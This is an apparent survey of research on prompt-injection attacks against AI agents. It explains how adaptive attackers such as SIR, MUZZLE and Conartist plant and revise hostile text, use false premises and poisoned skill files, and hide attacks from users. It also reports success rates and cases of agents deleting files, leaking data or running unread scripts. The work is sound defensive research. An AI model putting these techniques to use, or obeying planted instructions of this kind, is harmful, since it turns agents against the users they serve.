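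It is less certain how often StepJack drew agents away from their users' tasks. GPT-5.4 completed the user's task in 55.21 percent of cases under StepJack, compared with 85.59 percent when the planted text made one direct request. The difference comes to 175 cases, exactly the number in which StepJack delivered no attack. If the count treats those cases as unfinished user tasks, most of the drop reflects failed planning rather than distracted agents. The low success rate would not change, but the claim that agents often begin the planted steps and then abandon them would rest mainly on Rong and colleagues' reading of the failed runs.

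In STAC, by contrast, agents usually took the last step. This may be largely because the request appeared to come from the user, whom an agent has more reason to obey than a forum post. The last step can also look routine, such as deleting old ZIP files. A sequence planted on the web has to keep the agent cooperating until the end, and if the text is fixed, the attacker can't respond to an objection they didn't anticipate. Attackers who can test the text against an agent and revise it can work around this limit.

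### When agents refuse

A multi-step attack is more likely to succeed if an agent becomes less likely to detect harm once it has started work. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found signs of this with OS-Blind, a set of 300 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. The user's instruction is harmless in every task, but carrying it out can cause harm.

In 159 tasks, the danger lies in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords or passing on an abusive message. Some of these tasks involve no attacker. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. By this measure, the rate was 73.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These are not injection success rates,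 because not all of the harms are prompt injections.

Ding and colleagues also recorded when agents first refused, leaving out the 50 pop-up tasks. When either Claude model refused, it almost always did so at the first step. After the fifth step, the models refused only one or two tasks per step, although they had up to 15 steps. Ding and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess danger when they first encounter a task and rarely reconsider while carrying it out.

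The timing alone doesn't prove this, because an alert agent refuses immediately if the danger is obvious on the first screen, so the tasks that continue are the ones where the danger is harder to notice. The records of individual runs are better evidence. In one task, Opus 4.5 correctly identified a gambling site and still wrote a strategy guide for it. In the tasks with malicious code in a software project, both models ran the setup scripts without ever reading them.

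Other results suggest that caution can return later in a run. In the March 2026 version of their study, Liao and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in half the cases, even though it met the planted comment only partway through its work. Rong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often skips a suspicious operation and continues with the user's task without explaining why. A count of explicit refusals, like the one in OS-Blind, would exclude these cases. The finding that safety behaviour rarely returns may therefore apply mainly to explicit refusals by the 2025 models that Ding and colleagues tested.

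### When the agent system divides the task itself

Some agent systems split tasks into steps as part of their normal operation, even when there is no attacker. In CoAct-1, an orchestrator model breaks the user's request into subtasks, and an operator model carries them out on the screen. On OS-Blind, the attack success rate rose from 73.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone to 92.7 percent when it served as the operator for a GPT-5 orchestrator.

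Ding and colleagues tested whether the division itself was responsible. They chose 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but that CoAct-1 had not refused in any of three runs. They then gave Sonnet 4.5 either the original instruction or the orchestrator's complete list of subtasks. The attack success rate was 27.9 percent with the original instruction and 79.1 percent with the list. The gap is probably larger than it would be for typical tasks, because the researchers selected tasks on which the two systems had differed, but it would be hard to explain if the wording of the subtasks had no effect.

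Sonnet 4.5 received all the subtasks together, so missing information about later steps cannot explain the result. Ding and colleagues also asked the model to work out the user's original purpose from the list and the first screenshot. When they used the instructions it reconstructed, the rate was 86.1 percent. Seeing all the steps is therefore not enough protection if their description leaves out what made the task look dangerous.

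The size of the subtasks also mattered. In another test, on 80 tasks, Ding and colleagues varied how many screen actions the operator could take per subtask while keeping the total at 20. The orchestrator refused five tasks at a limit of two or five actions, seven at a limit of ten, and 15 when the whole task went to the operator as one piece. The operator refused only one or two at any setting. Ding and colleagues think handing over the task in one piece makes the orchestrator write out a full plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, while a two-action subtask may only involve typing a username.

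## Attacks that learn from the agent's responses

An attacker who can watch an attack fail can often improve it, for example by moving a planted comment that the agent never opened or rewriting one that it read and ignored. Researchers call an attack adaptive when its author revises it based on how the target agent or its defences responded. Several teams have automated this work by having one language model write attacks on another.

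### Propose, run, score, revise, remember

The automated systems share a basic cycle. A model writes an injection, and the software plants it in a private copy of a website. The software then starts the target agent on an ordinary task and records the run, and a script or another model scores the outcome. If the attack failed, a model reviews the record, suggests why and writes a new version. The software resets the website and the desktop before the next attempt. Some systems also apply what they learn from one case to others.

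Feedback can be more or less informative. In the photo-tool example, an attacker given only a score would learn that the agent did not create the extra file, but not why. A full record might show that the agent never scrolled down to the comment, or that it read the comment and doubted the stranger who wrote it, and these failures call for different revisions.

*EVA*, *IterInject* and *GPT-Red* differ widely in design. *EVA* (2025) tests GUI agents with hostile pop-ups. It evolves the wording over many practice runs, finds patterns in the results and uses them to write new attacks that get only one try. Wording affected success more than visual layout did. First drafts also quickly evolved into working attacks, which suggests that effective wordings are common and that blocking known ones would leave many others.

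*IterInject* (2026) uses a model to rewrite the attack after each failure, based on a structured diagnosis of that failure, and improves its stock of starting texts as it runs. The tests used agents that call tools, not GUI agents. Rewriting also made the attacks measurably more effective against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is better defended than most test agents.

*GPT-Red* (2026) trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward. What the attacker learns is stored in those weights, so nobody can read it as a list of lessons. During training, the attacker can edit only a designated part of what the defending model receives. Some of the training environments use screenshots of a computer.

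The table compares these systems with StepJack and with three others that this section examines more closely: MUZZLE, SIR and Conartist. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for attacking browser agents. Xiong and colleagues developed SIR, and Rong and colleagues developed Conartist.

| System | Feedback from the target agent | What changes between attempts | What carries over to other cases |
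|---|---|---|---|
| StepJack | None | Nothing after planting | Nothing |
| *EVA* | Whether the agent took the bait, rejected it or ignored it | Wording of a pop-up | Patterns extracted from earlier attacks |
| *IterInject* | A structured diagnosis of each failure | Wording of the planted text | Improved starting texts |
| *GPT-Red* | Rewards during training | The attacking model's weights | The trained model |
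| MUZZLE | Full record of the run, including messages between agent and model | Location and wording | Nothing |
| SIR | Screens, actions, any returned reasoning, and the outcome | Wording of one forum comment | Short lessons in plain language |
| Conartist | Visible actions, tool results and refusals | Planted content, even during a run | Records of past attempts and reusable strategies |

### MUZZLE: choosing the place as well as the words

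In most tests, a researcher decides where to plant the injection. MUZZLE automates that decision. It first records the target agent completing a task with no attack present. It then identifies the parts of each page that the agent read and ranks them by factors such as how visible they are to the agent and whether an ordinary user could write there.

MUZZLE then looks for wording that works in the best-ranked place. To save time, it first tests candidates on the model alone, with the context the agent would have on reaching that page. It then puts the most promising text into the site for a full run. If the agent reads the text and ignores it, MUZZLE rewrites it. If the text never reaches the model, MUZZLE tries the next place. The search ends when the attack succeeds or no places are left, and MUZZLE doesn't reuse what it learned for the next goal.

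Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE in a sandbox with a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. The attacker's goals included deleting the user's account, posting a scam link and stealing a password. They ran the whole search five times for each goal, and a person verified every success.

They report 44 distinct attacks. This equals the number of successful searches out of 100, so it counts repeated successes at the same goal separately. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-32B, all well behind today's best models, and none of the agents had defences designed for prompt injection.

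For GPT-4o in Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, revising the attack rarely made the agent adopt the attacker's goal if it had ignored the first version, but often helped a partly successful attack reach that goal. Before any revision, the agent adopted the goal in 40 of 55 searches and completed it in nine. By the end, it had adopted the goal in 43 and completed it in 18. The benefit was clearest when the attack led from one site to another, where no search succeeded before revision and three did afterwards.

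Some of this gain may come from repetition, because each revision gave the agent another chance to fall for the attack. Syros and colleagues did not replant the original texts to see how often they would have worked on a second try.

The models also differed in how often they completed the attacker's goal after adopting it. On the forum, GPT-4.1 adopted the goal in 10 of 15 searches and completed it in all 10. GPT-4o adopted it in 12 but completed it in only 7, often returning to the user's task partway through.

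To test the parts of MUZZLE separately, the researchers turned off revision and ran one goal five times in each of several configurations. The attack succeeded only when MUZZLE chose both the place and the wording, in two of five runs. It never succeeded in a randomly chosen place or in the title of a discussion, but the title field was too short for any of the texts, so that result is weak evidence about whether titles are a good place to attack. In the main experiment, five searches with the same goal produced no successes before revision, so the difference between zero and two may be chance.

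MUZZLE's highest published success rate is 86.7 percent, over ten runs on each of three sites. In the same comparison, WASP, an earlier set of attacks written by hand, succeeded 20 percent of the time. The researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7 percent measures how reliably a successful text works again. The 44 percent is closer to how often a search finds a working attack.

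### SIR's objective

SIR stands for "self-improving red-teaming"; red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Xiong and colleagues express the attacker's aim as an equation. For a single case, the ideal text to plant, z*, is:

```
z* = arg max over z in Z of Pr[ O_adv(s) = 1 and O_ben(s) = 1 ]

where s ~ P_V( · | b, E[z] )
```

The symbols mean the following:

- `z` is a text the attacker might plant, and `Z` is the set of all texts the rules of the test allow.
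- `b` is the user's request.
- `E` is the starting state of the website and desktop, and `E[z]` is the same state with `z` planted in the permitted place.
- `V` is the target agent, including its harness.
- `s` is the final state of the website and desktop after the run.
- `P_V( · | b, E[z] )` is the probability distribution over final states when agent `V` receives request `b` in environment `E[z]`. The symbol `~` means that `s` is drawn from this distribution.
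- `O_adv(s)` is 1 if the final state meets the attacker's goal and 0 if not. `O_ben(s)` does the same for the user's task.
- `Pr` is the probability that both checks return 1, and `arg max` selects the text that makes this probability highest.

The equation uses a probability because the same agent can behave differently in two runs with the same text on the screen. The probability measures joint success because both checks must return 1.

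SIR doesn't calculate this probability. It runs the agent once with each text it tries, and stops at the first joint success or after ten attempts. Its published success rate is therefore the share of cases with a joint success within ten attempts.

### Lessons from failed runs

SIR starts with 11 general principles, written by the researchers, about what a planted text might say and how to present it. For each attempt, an attacker model, Grok 4.3, drafts a text for the case, selects a few principles and rewrites the draft to follow them.

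When an attempt fails, the same model receives a short summary of the run, identifies what seems to have stopped the attack, and proposes a new principle that might get around it. The software removes near-duplicates and keeps up to five learned principles in a library that all cases share. Because the principles are written in plain English, the attacker model can use them in the next case without retraining.

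The model's explanation for a failure may be wrong. Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to any defence, such as when the agent achieves the attacker's goal but doesn't finish the user's task. SIR also adds a principle to the library before testing it in later attempts.

Xiong and colleagues tested SIR on the same 50 forum cases from RedTeamCUA that they used for StepJack. They compared it with RedTeamCUA's fixed template and with a version of SIR that used only the original 11 principles. The table gives joint success per case.

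| Target model | Fixed template, one attempt | SIR without feedback, up to 10 attempts | SIR with feedback, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% (8 of 50) | 34% (17 of 50) | 54% (27 of 50) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% (2 of 50) | 10% (5 of 50) | 24% (12 of 50) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% (0 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) | 28% (14 of 50) |

A developer who tested Gemini 3.5 Flash only with the template would have seen no successful attacks. On the same cases, SIR's success rate was 8 percent without feedback and rose to 14, 20 and 28 percent over three rounds of feedback, according to the project page by Xiong and colleagues.

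The fairest comparison is between the last two columns of the table, because both versions of SIR had the same limit on attempts. Feedback added ten successful cases against Opus 4.6, seven against Opus 4.8 and ten against Gemini. The gap between the template and SIR without feedback is harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to tailoring the text to each case, and argue that repeating the template would only plant the same words again. But under their equation, the same words can produce different outcomes, so ten attempts with the template might have succeeded more often than one.

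The success rate over ten attempts can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is on a single errand. If every case against Opus 4.8 were equally easy and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 2.7 percent per attempt would produce 24 percent over ten, and the successful cases would have needed about 5.3 attempts on average. They actually needed 3.2, so some cases were probably much easier than others.

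Against Opus 4.6, the average was only 1.2 attempts, so at least 21 of the 27 successes came on the first attempt. Those first attempts could benefit from failures in other cases, because SIR adds each new principle to the library immediately. The results may therefore depend on the order of the cases, and Xiong and colleagues list repeating the experiment in random orders as future work.

Success also depended on the attacker's goal. SIR got agents to delete files in 7, 5 and 4 of 14 cases against Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini respectively. It got them to send out private data in only 2, 1 and 1 of 10 cases. The agents completed the user's task in 94 to 98 percent of all cases, so the user would seldom have had a failed task as a warning.

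The rates are imprecise because there are only 50 cases. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 40 to 67 percent for Opus 4.6, 14 to 37 percent for Opus 4.8 and 18 to 42 percent for Gemini. The cases also have limited variety, since each uses one of two errands, setting up a browser extension or creating a terminal shortcut.

Cost limited the size of the experiment. One round of 50 cases cost about $150 for Opus 4.6, $250 for Opus 4.8 and $25 for Gemini, nearly all of it for running the target agent. Writing the planted text cost about two cents per case.

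### Conartist: making the unwanted action seem necessary

Rong and colleagues noticed that an agent may refuse a risky action when it seems unrelated to the user's task, but carry it out when it seems to be part of the task. Conartist exploits this with false premises, which are plausible but untrue statements that make an unwanted action appear necessary. The comment claiming that the photo tool needs an extra file is a simple example.

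Conartist has a practice phase and a live phase. During practice, it monitors the agent's visible behaviour and can change the planted content while the agent is working. It uses hand-written rules to track which premises it has planted, which it has already used and whether the agent has shown suspicion. It then uses the rules to recommend whether to add a premise, build on an existing one or change approach, and a language model writes the text. Conartist abandons an attempt if the signs of suspicion become too strong. It also records failed attempts and uses them to guide later ones.

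In the live phase, Conartist chooses from its stored strategies. It no longer has access to the agent's run and can use only what an outsider might observe, such as a visit to a link the attacker controls.

The main experiment used the same 576 tool-use cases in OpenClaw as the StepJack test, with the same three-attempt limit and definition of success. The researchers adapted MUZZLE to this setting for comparison.

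| Target model | Conartist | Adapted MUZZLE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 32.12% | 17.71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.92% | 11.28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.35% | 7.12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.19% | 5.56% |

Against Qwen3.5-Plus, Conartist succeeded in 15.63 percent of cases on the first attempt, 22.40 percent within two attempts and 32.12 percent within three. The corresponding rates for MUZZLE were 7.47, 12.15 and 17.71 percent. Conartist was well ahead before either system could learn from a failed attempt, but it could also adjust its premises within an attempt, which gave it more opportunity to adapt than MUZZLE had.

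Success rates varied widely by type of task. Against GPT-5.4, Conartist succeeded in 54 percent of the database cases but in none of the 56 web-browsing cases. Its web-browsing rate was below its overall rate for every model, and the highest was 17.86 percent. MUZZLE did better than Conartist in a few categories, including tasks against Qwen3.5-Plus that involved documents or settings.

The GUI test was much smaller, with 24 forum cases from RedTeamCUA that combined two user tasks with 12 attacker goals. Against Qwen3.5-Plus, Conartist succeeded in 16 cases (66.67 percent) and MUZZLE in nine (37.50 percent). Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had additional screening by Anthropic's service, Conartist succeeded in four (16.67 percent). On Qwen3.5-Plus, the interval formula that Xiong and colleagues use gives a range of about 47 to 82 percent for Conartist and 21 to 57 percent for MUZZLE. Conartist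 probably does better on these cases, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

Rong and colleagues also removed parts of Conartist one at a time. The table shows success rates against Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Version of Conartist | OpenClaw, 576 cases | GUI test, 24 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 32.12% | 66.67% |
| Without the rules that track progress | 10.24% | 12.50% |
| Without adapting the premises | 1.91% | 29.17% |
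| Without reusing lessons from the agent's safety checks | 2.08% | 58.33% |

Reusing lessons from safety checks appears essential in OpenClaw but made a difference of only two cases in the GUI test. The two weakest versions of Conartist also did surprisingly badly in OpenClaw. They succeeded less often than a fixed sequence of steps that people wrote in advance, which worked in 2.95 percent of cases. Perhaps removing one part stops the rest from working properly. The experiment therefore shows that the complete system needs these parts, but not how much each would contribute to a different attack.

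Conartist cost 8 to 12 cents per case in OpenClaw, depending on the target model. In the GUI test, it cost $0.92 for Qwen3.5-Plus, $2.63 for GPT-5.4 and $4.42 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A case took about two minutes in OpenClaw and 52 minutes in the GUI test, where the software had to start a virtual machine, plant text through the interface and process screenshots. An individual attacker could afford these prices, but large GUI experiments are expensive for researchers.

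### How fair the comparisons are

Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Rong and colleagues compared SIR with Conartist. Each team compared its own system with versions of older attacks that it had set up itself. Their success rates don't show which system is stronger, because the studies used different models, cases, attempt limits and definitions of success.

Xiong and colleagues had to reimplement MUZZLE because the original attacks web agents in a different environment. They restricted it to one forum comment, which disabled its search for a good location. SIR had the same restriction, so the comparison of how well the two systems revise text was reasonable. But the reimplementation screened candidate texts using a short written description of the situation instead of the context from a real run, as the original does, and this may have led it to choose weaker texts.

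The adapted MUZZLE achieved joint success in 14 percent of cases against Opus 4.6, 8 percent against Opus 4.8 and 6 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both systems could run the full agent up to ten times per case. MUZZLE could also use model calls to screen up to ten candidates before each run, while SIR used extra calls to analyse its failures. Xiong and colleagues did not match the total number of calls between the two systems, and they acknowledge that the comparison alone cannot show that the learned principles caused SIR's advantage. The test with and without feedback is better evidence that they did.

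The size of SIR's lead also depends on how success is defined. Against Opus 4.8, SIR achieved joint success in 12 cases and StepJack in six. When only the attacker's goal is counted, SIR still succeeded in 12 cases but StepJack succeeded in nine, even though StepJack got only one attempt per case. The stricter measure favours SIR because SIR is designed to achieve joint success and treats anything less as a failure to learn from.

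SIR, MUZZLE and Conartist also get far more feedback from practice runs than they would from a real task, where the attacker may get only one attempt and never learn the result. When Rong and colleagues tried to reproduce these conditions by withholding feedback and changing the user's task, Conartist's success rate fell below 4 percent.

Practising on a private copy of the agent helps an attacker only if the finished attack works more than once. SIR stops as soon as a text succeeds, and Xiong and colleagues do not report how often successful texts work again on the same case. MUZZLE's 86.7 percent measures repeated success, but against older agents without dedicated defences.

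## How often attacks succeed against current agents, and why the figures disagree

Published attack success rates against recent agents range from zero to more than 75 percent. Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface a few months earlier, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. SIR, the self-improving attack, succeeded in 24 percent of cases against Opus 4.8 with ten attempts. Improvements in the models explain only part of this spread. The testers also counted different things and put very different amounts of effort into the attacks.

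### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design it. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents and eight agents that operate a screen. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

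Participants had more help than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. The agent had already reached the planted content, as in a decoupled evaluation, and had one turn to respond. Participants could read its response and try a new attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

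The definition of success was stricter than usual because the attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Overall success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For screen-operating agents, the average was 3.13 percent, with 1.1 percent for Opus 4.5 and 16.2 percent for Gemini. Both models were more vulnerable when operating screens than when using tools, where the rates were 0.6 and 8.9 percent. Participants found at least one attack that worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

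These rates are considerably lower because an attack must also stay hidden to count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply passed the check for concealment in about 53 percent of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5 percent. Opus 4.5's reply passed in 23.7 percent of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5 percent implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. A study that checked only the state of the machine would have reported a rate closer to 2 percent.

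The rates also depend on who was attacking. The competition counts every draft as an attempt, including those by beginners, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts against the same model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, nine times the competition's rate.

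All these models date from 2025. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, March 2026) announced plans for quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models.

### No successes in 140 attempts

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) provides the strongest sceptical evidence. It presents CUA-HandCrafted, a browser benchmark with 56 attack templates and 24 multi-step tasks on eight imitation websites, including a bank and a staff portal. Saban wrote the templates by hand in readable prose, based on descriptions in earlier papers, and did not use an automated process to optimise them.

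Most of the benchmark's 793 episodes, each a single run of one task, did not test current models: 564 were one-step tasks on the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Attacks on those succeeded about 6.5 percent of the time, always by getting the agent to stop work early, which shows that the software could detect a successful attack. Against the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Saban counts no successes in 140 multi-step episodes. That count excludes a banking task because its correct balance changed partway through the experiment. The exclusion seems reasonable, and including the task would add two apparent successes, for a rate of only 1.3 percent (two in 158).

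Saban argues that high published success rates come mostly from tests on retired models and on the weakest model in each study. The RL-Hammer attack is known for its 98 percent success rate against GPT-4o, but its rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 26 percent. Four of the six papers Saban audited tested models that are no longer available and did not include their optimised attack texts, so nobody can repeat their experiments. This criticism is fair and applies to the first RedTeamCUA results, but not to the later attacks on Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4.

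Saban's explanation for the gap is less convincing. Saban proposes that reinforcement learning produces strange wording that models haven't learned to reject, while hand-written approximations resemble the attacks in the models' training. To test this, Saban used an inexpensive automated attacker, which failed in all 100 attempts. But that attacker changed text at random and built on whatever scored better, and since every attempt scored zero, it had nothing to build on. Saban acknowledges that a stronger attacker might succeed.

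Other experiments suggest that attacks can succeed without strange wording. SIR's attacks are readable forum comments, written by a model that was not trained to write them. The hand-written sequence that Rong and colleagues used for comparison succeeded in 30 of 576 tool-use cases against GPT-5.4, one of the two models in Saban's count. Of those successes, 27 came from travel and database tasks and none from web browsing or email. Hand-written attacks can therefore succeed against GPT-5.4, though perhaps seldom in the browser tasks that Saban studied.

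Saban's versions also leave out much of what made the original attacks work. For example, Saban represented MUZZLE with one fixed template, run twice, without searching for a good location or rewriting the attack. The benchmark has no counterpart to RedTeamCUA.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with less reassuring results, Saban reran 50 cases from VPI-Bench, the earlier test of visible injections, on the two newer models. These cases are not among the 140. The agents began the attacker's task in one of 30 pop-up cases, but in five of 20 cases where the injected text was part of the page's ordinary content. Login screens in the test environment stopped most of these attempts before they did any damage.

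### The same models in a coding test

Saban also tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as coding agents, with the attack placed in a skill file, a document of instructions that the agent loads at the start of a session. The best hand-written attack succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models to resist injections in browsers, which researchers have tested heavily, but that this training has not carried over to coding.

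Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40 of 120 attempts across three methods, but all 40 successes came from one method. Six methods averaged a 66.8 percent success rate against GPT-5.4, so it was vulnerable to a wider range of attacks.

Two other sources found coding agents comparatively safe. In the competition, attacks on coding agents had the lowest success rate of the three settings, at 2.51 percent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that all 200 of Anthropic's attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the skill file, because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file and have much less reason to obey a comment in somebody's code. Saban's result is good evidence that poisoned skill files are dangerous, but it doesn't show that coding agents in general are easier to hijack than browser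 agents. The scoring also differed, since a language model judged the coding runs and software checked the browser runs for telltale values.

### What developers report

Anthropic publishes more injection results than its competitors, mainly in system cards, the documents it releases with new models. The cards give separate attack success rates for different settings and numbers of attempts. "Safeguards" in the table below means protections outside the model, such as classifiers that screen incoming text.

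| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | None | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Improved set | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

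The first two rows come from Anthropic, which used its own adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. The other rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat. The browser rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded, while the 200-attempt rates are how often at least one attempt in 200 succeeded, so they are not comparable.

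Later models did much better in Anthropic's tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts against that model in computer use succeeded 0.43 percent of the time. The rate was 12.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure matches the rate without safeguards in the table.

The zero for Opus 5 appears in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article reports that attacks in a broader Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of its Cowork product, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even with the extra safeguards off. But Anthropic first developed that test for the pilot of its Chrome extension, and an attack set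 several model generations old provides little evidence about what a new attacker might try.

Newer models are not always harder to attack. *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, a blog post about the Opus 4.8 system card, points out that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0 percent against Opus 4.7.

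Other companies publish much less information. VentureBeat compared safety documents published up to late May 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks arriving through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google's documents for Gemini 3.x gave no injection results. Most of the alarming percentages for recent models are for Claude, partly because Anthropic publishes them. But in the competition, where most of the models faced the same scenarios, the Claude and GPT models were the hardest to attack.

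Government institutes have mostly contributed to joint tests. VentureBeat credits the Agent Red Teaming benchmark to both Gray Swan and the UK institute. Gray Swan also gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all the attacks from the competition so they could run the tests themselves.

Security vendors sell protection, so their incentive is the opposite of developers'. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. This claim is a reason to doubt that any provider has solved the problem, but it doesn't include a success rate for agents that operate a screen.

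### Changing one condition at a time

Comparing headline figures from different studies rarely shows why they differ. Comparisons within a study are more useful because the researchers kept most conditions the same. Each row below gives the lower and higher rate from one such comparison.

| What changed | Agent and test | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method | GPT-5.4, 576 tool-use cases, up to three attempts | 0% (one direct request) | 21.35% (Conartist) |
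| Number of attempts | Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% (1 attempt) | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| Safeguards | Opus 4.5, browser | 1.4% (improved set) | 8.0% (none) |
| User's approval | Operator, RedTeamCUA | 7.6% (a pause counts as failure) | 30.9% (user approves everything) |
| Completion | GPT-4o, RedTeamCUA | 66.2% (completed) | 92.5% (attempted) |
| Placement | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, VPI-Bench rerun | 3.3% (pop-ups) | 25% (page content) |
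| Attacker's goal | Opus 4.8, SIR | 10% (send out private data) | 36% (delete files) |

In the first row, Rong and colleagues found that a single direct request never worked against any of their four tool-use models, in 576 cases each. Conartist succeeded in 17 to 32 percent of the same cases, depending on the model. Testing only direct requests would have made all four models look secure, so a zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

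A model can look vulnerable in one test and safe in another because the tests include different safeguards. Researchers usually connect a model to their own harness, which leaves out the safeguards the developer adds to the finished product. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, for instance, describes classifiers that scan web pages before the model reads them, rules about which links the agent may open, and a separate agent that checks proposed actions. A test of the model alone skips all of these. That suits a company building its own agent on the bare model, but somebody deciding whether to use Google's product needs a test that includes them.

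How a study defines an attack can affect the reported success rate more than any of these conditions. Ding and colleagues report attack success rates above 90 percent for most agents on OS-Blind, but some of its tasks have no attacker, so those rates and the competition's 0.5 percent measure different kinds of failure.

The last two rows of the table rest on small numbers, with one of 30 and five of 20 for placement, and one of ten and five of 14 for the goal. The placement pattern is more believable than the new counts alone would make it, because it also appeared in the original VPI-Bench results, where some Claude agents resisted pop-ups but followed planted messages.

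### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For *p* = 0.5 percent, the competition's rate for Opus 4.5, this gives 39 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 1,000. Dziemian similarly notes that a deployed agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. But most of those texts contain no attack. The 0.5 percent is the success rate of people deliberately attacking a known task, so *n* should be the number of such attacks the agent encounters, which nobody has measured.

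The formula also fails when some cases are easier than others. Suppose that the 0.5 percent comes entirely from the 13 scenarios in which somebody succeeded against Opus 4.5, and that participants spread their attempts evenly over all 37. The success rate would then be about 1.4 percent in each of the 13 and zero in the other 24. After 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would have succeeded in about 76 percent of the vulnerable ones, or 27 percent of all 37. Further attempts could never raise that above 35 percent, whereas the formula's prediction would approach 100 percent. The real scenarios probably don't divide so cleanly, but any variation between them makes the formula overestimate the share that an attacker would break.

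Mathematically, if case *i* has its own success probability *p_i* and attempts within a case are independent, then:

```
average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]  ≤  1 − (1 − average p_i)^n
```

The two sides are equal for a single attempt, or when all the cases are equally easy to attack. Otherwise, attacks succeed on the easy cases early, and later attempts are made on the harder ones. The published results fit this pattern.

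| Attack and target | First attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conartist, Qwen3.5-Plus, tool use | 15.63% | 2 | 28.8% | 22.40% |
| Conartist, Qwen3.5-Plus, tool use | 15.63% | 3 | 39.9% | 32.12% |
| Conartist, Qwen3.5-Plus, graphical interface | 54.17% | 3 | 90.4% | 66.67% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
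| Gray Swan's strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts 86 percent after ten attempts, but the measured figure was lower than that even after 200. Some of the scenarios must have been much harder than the average suggests.

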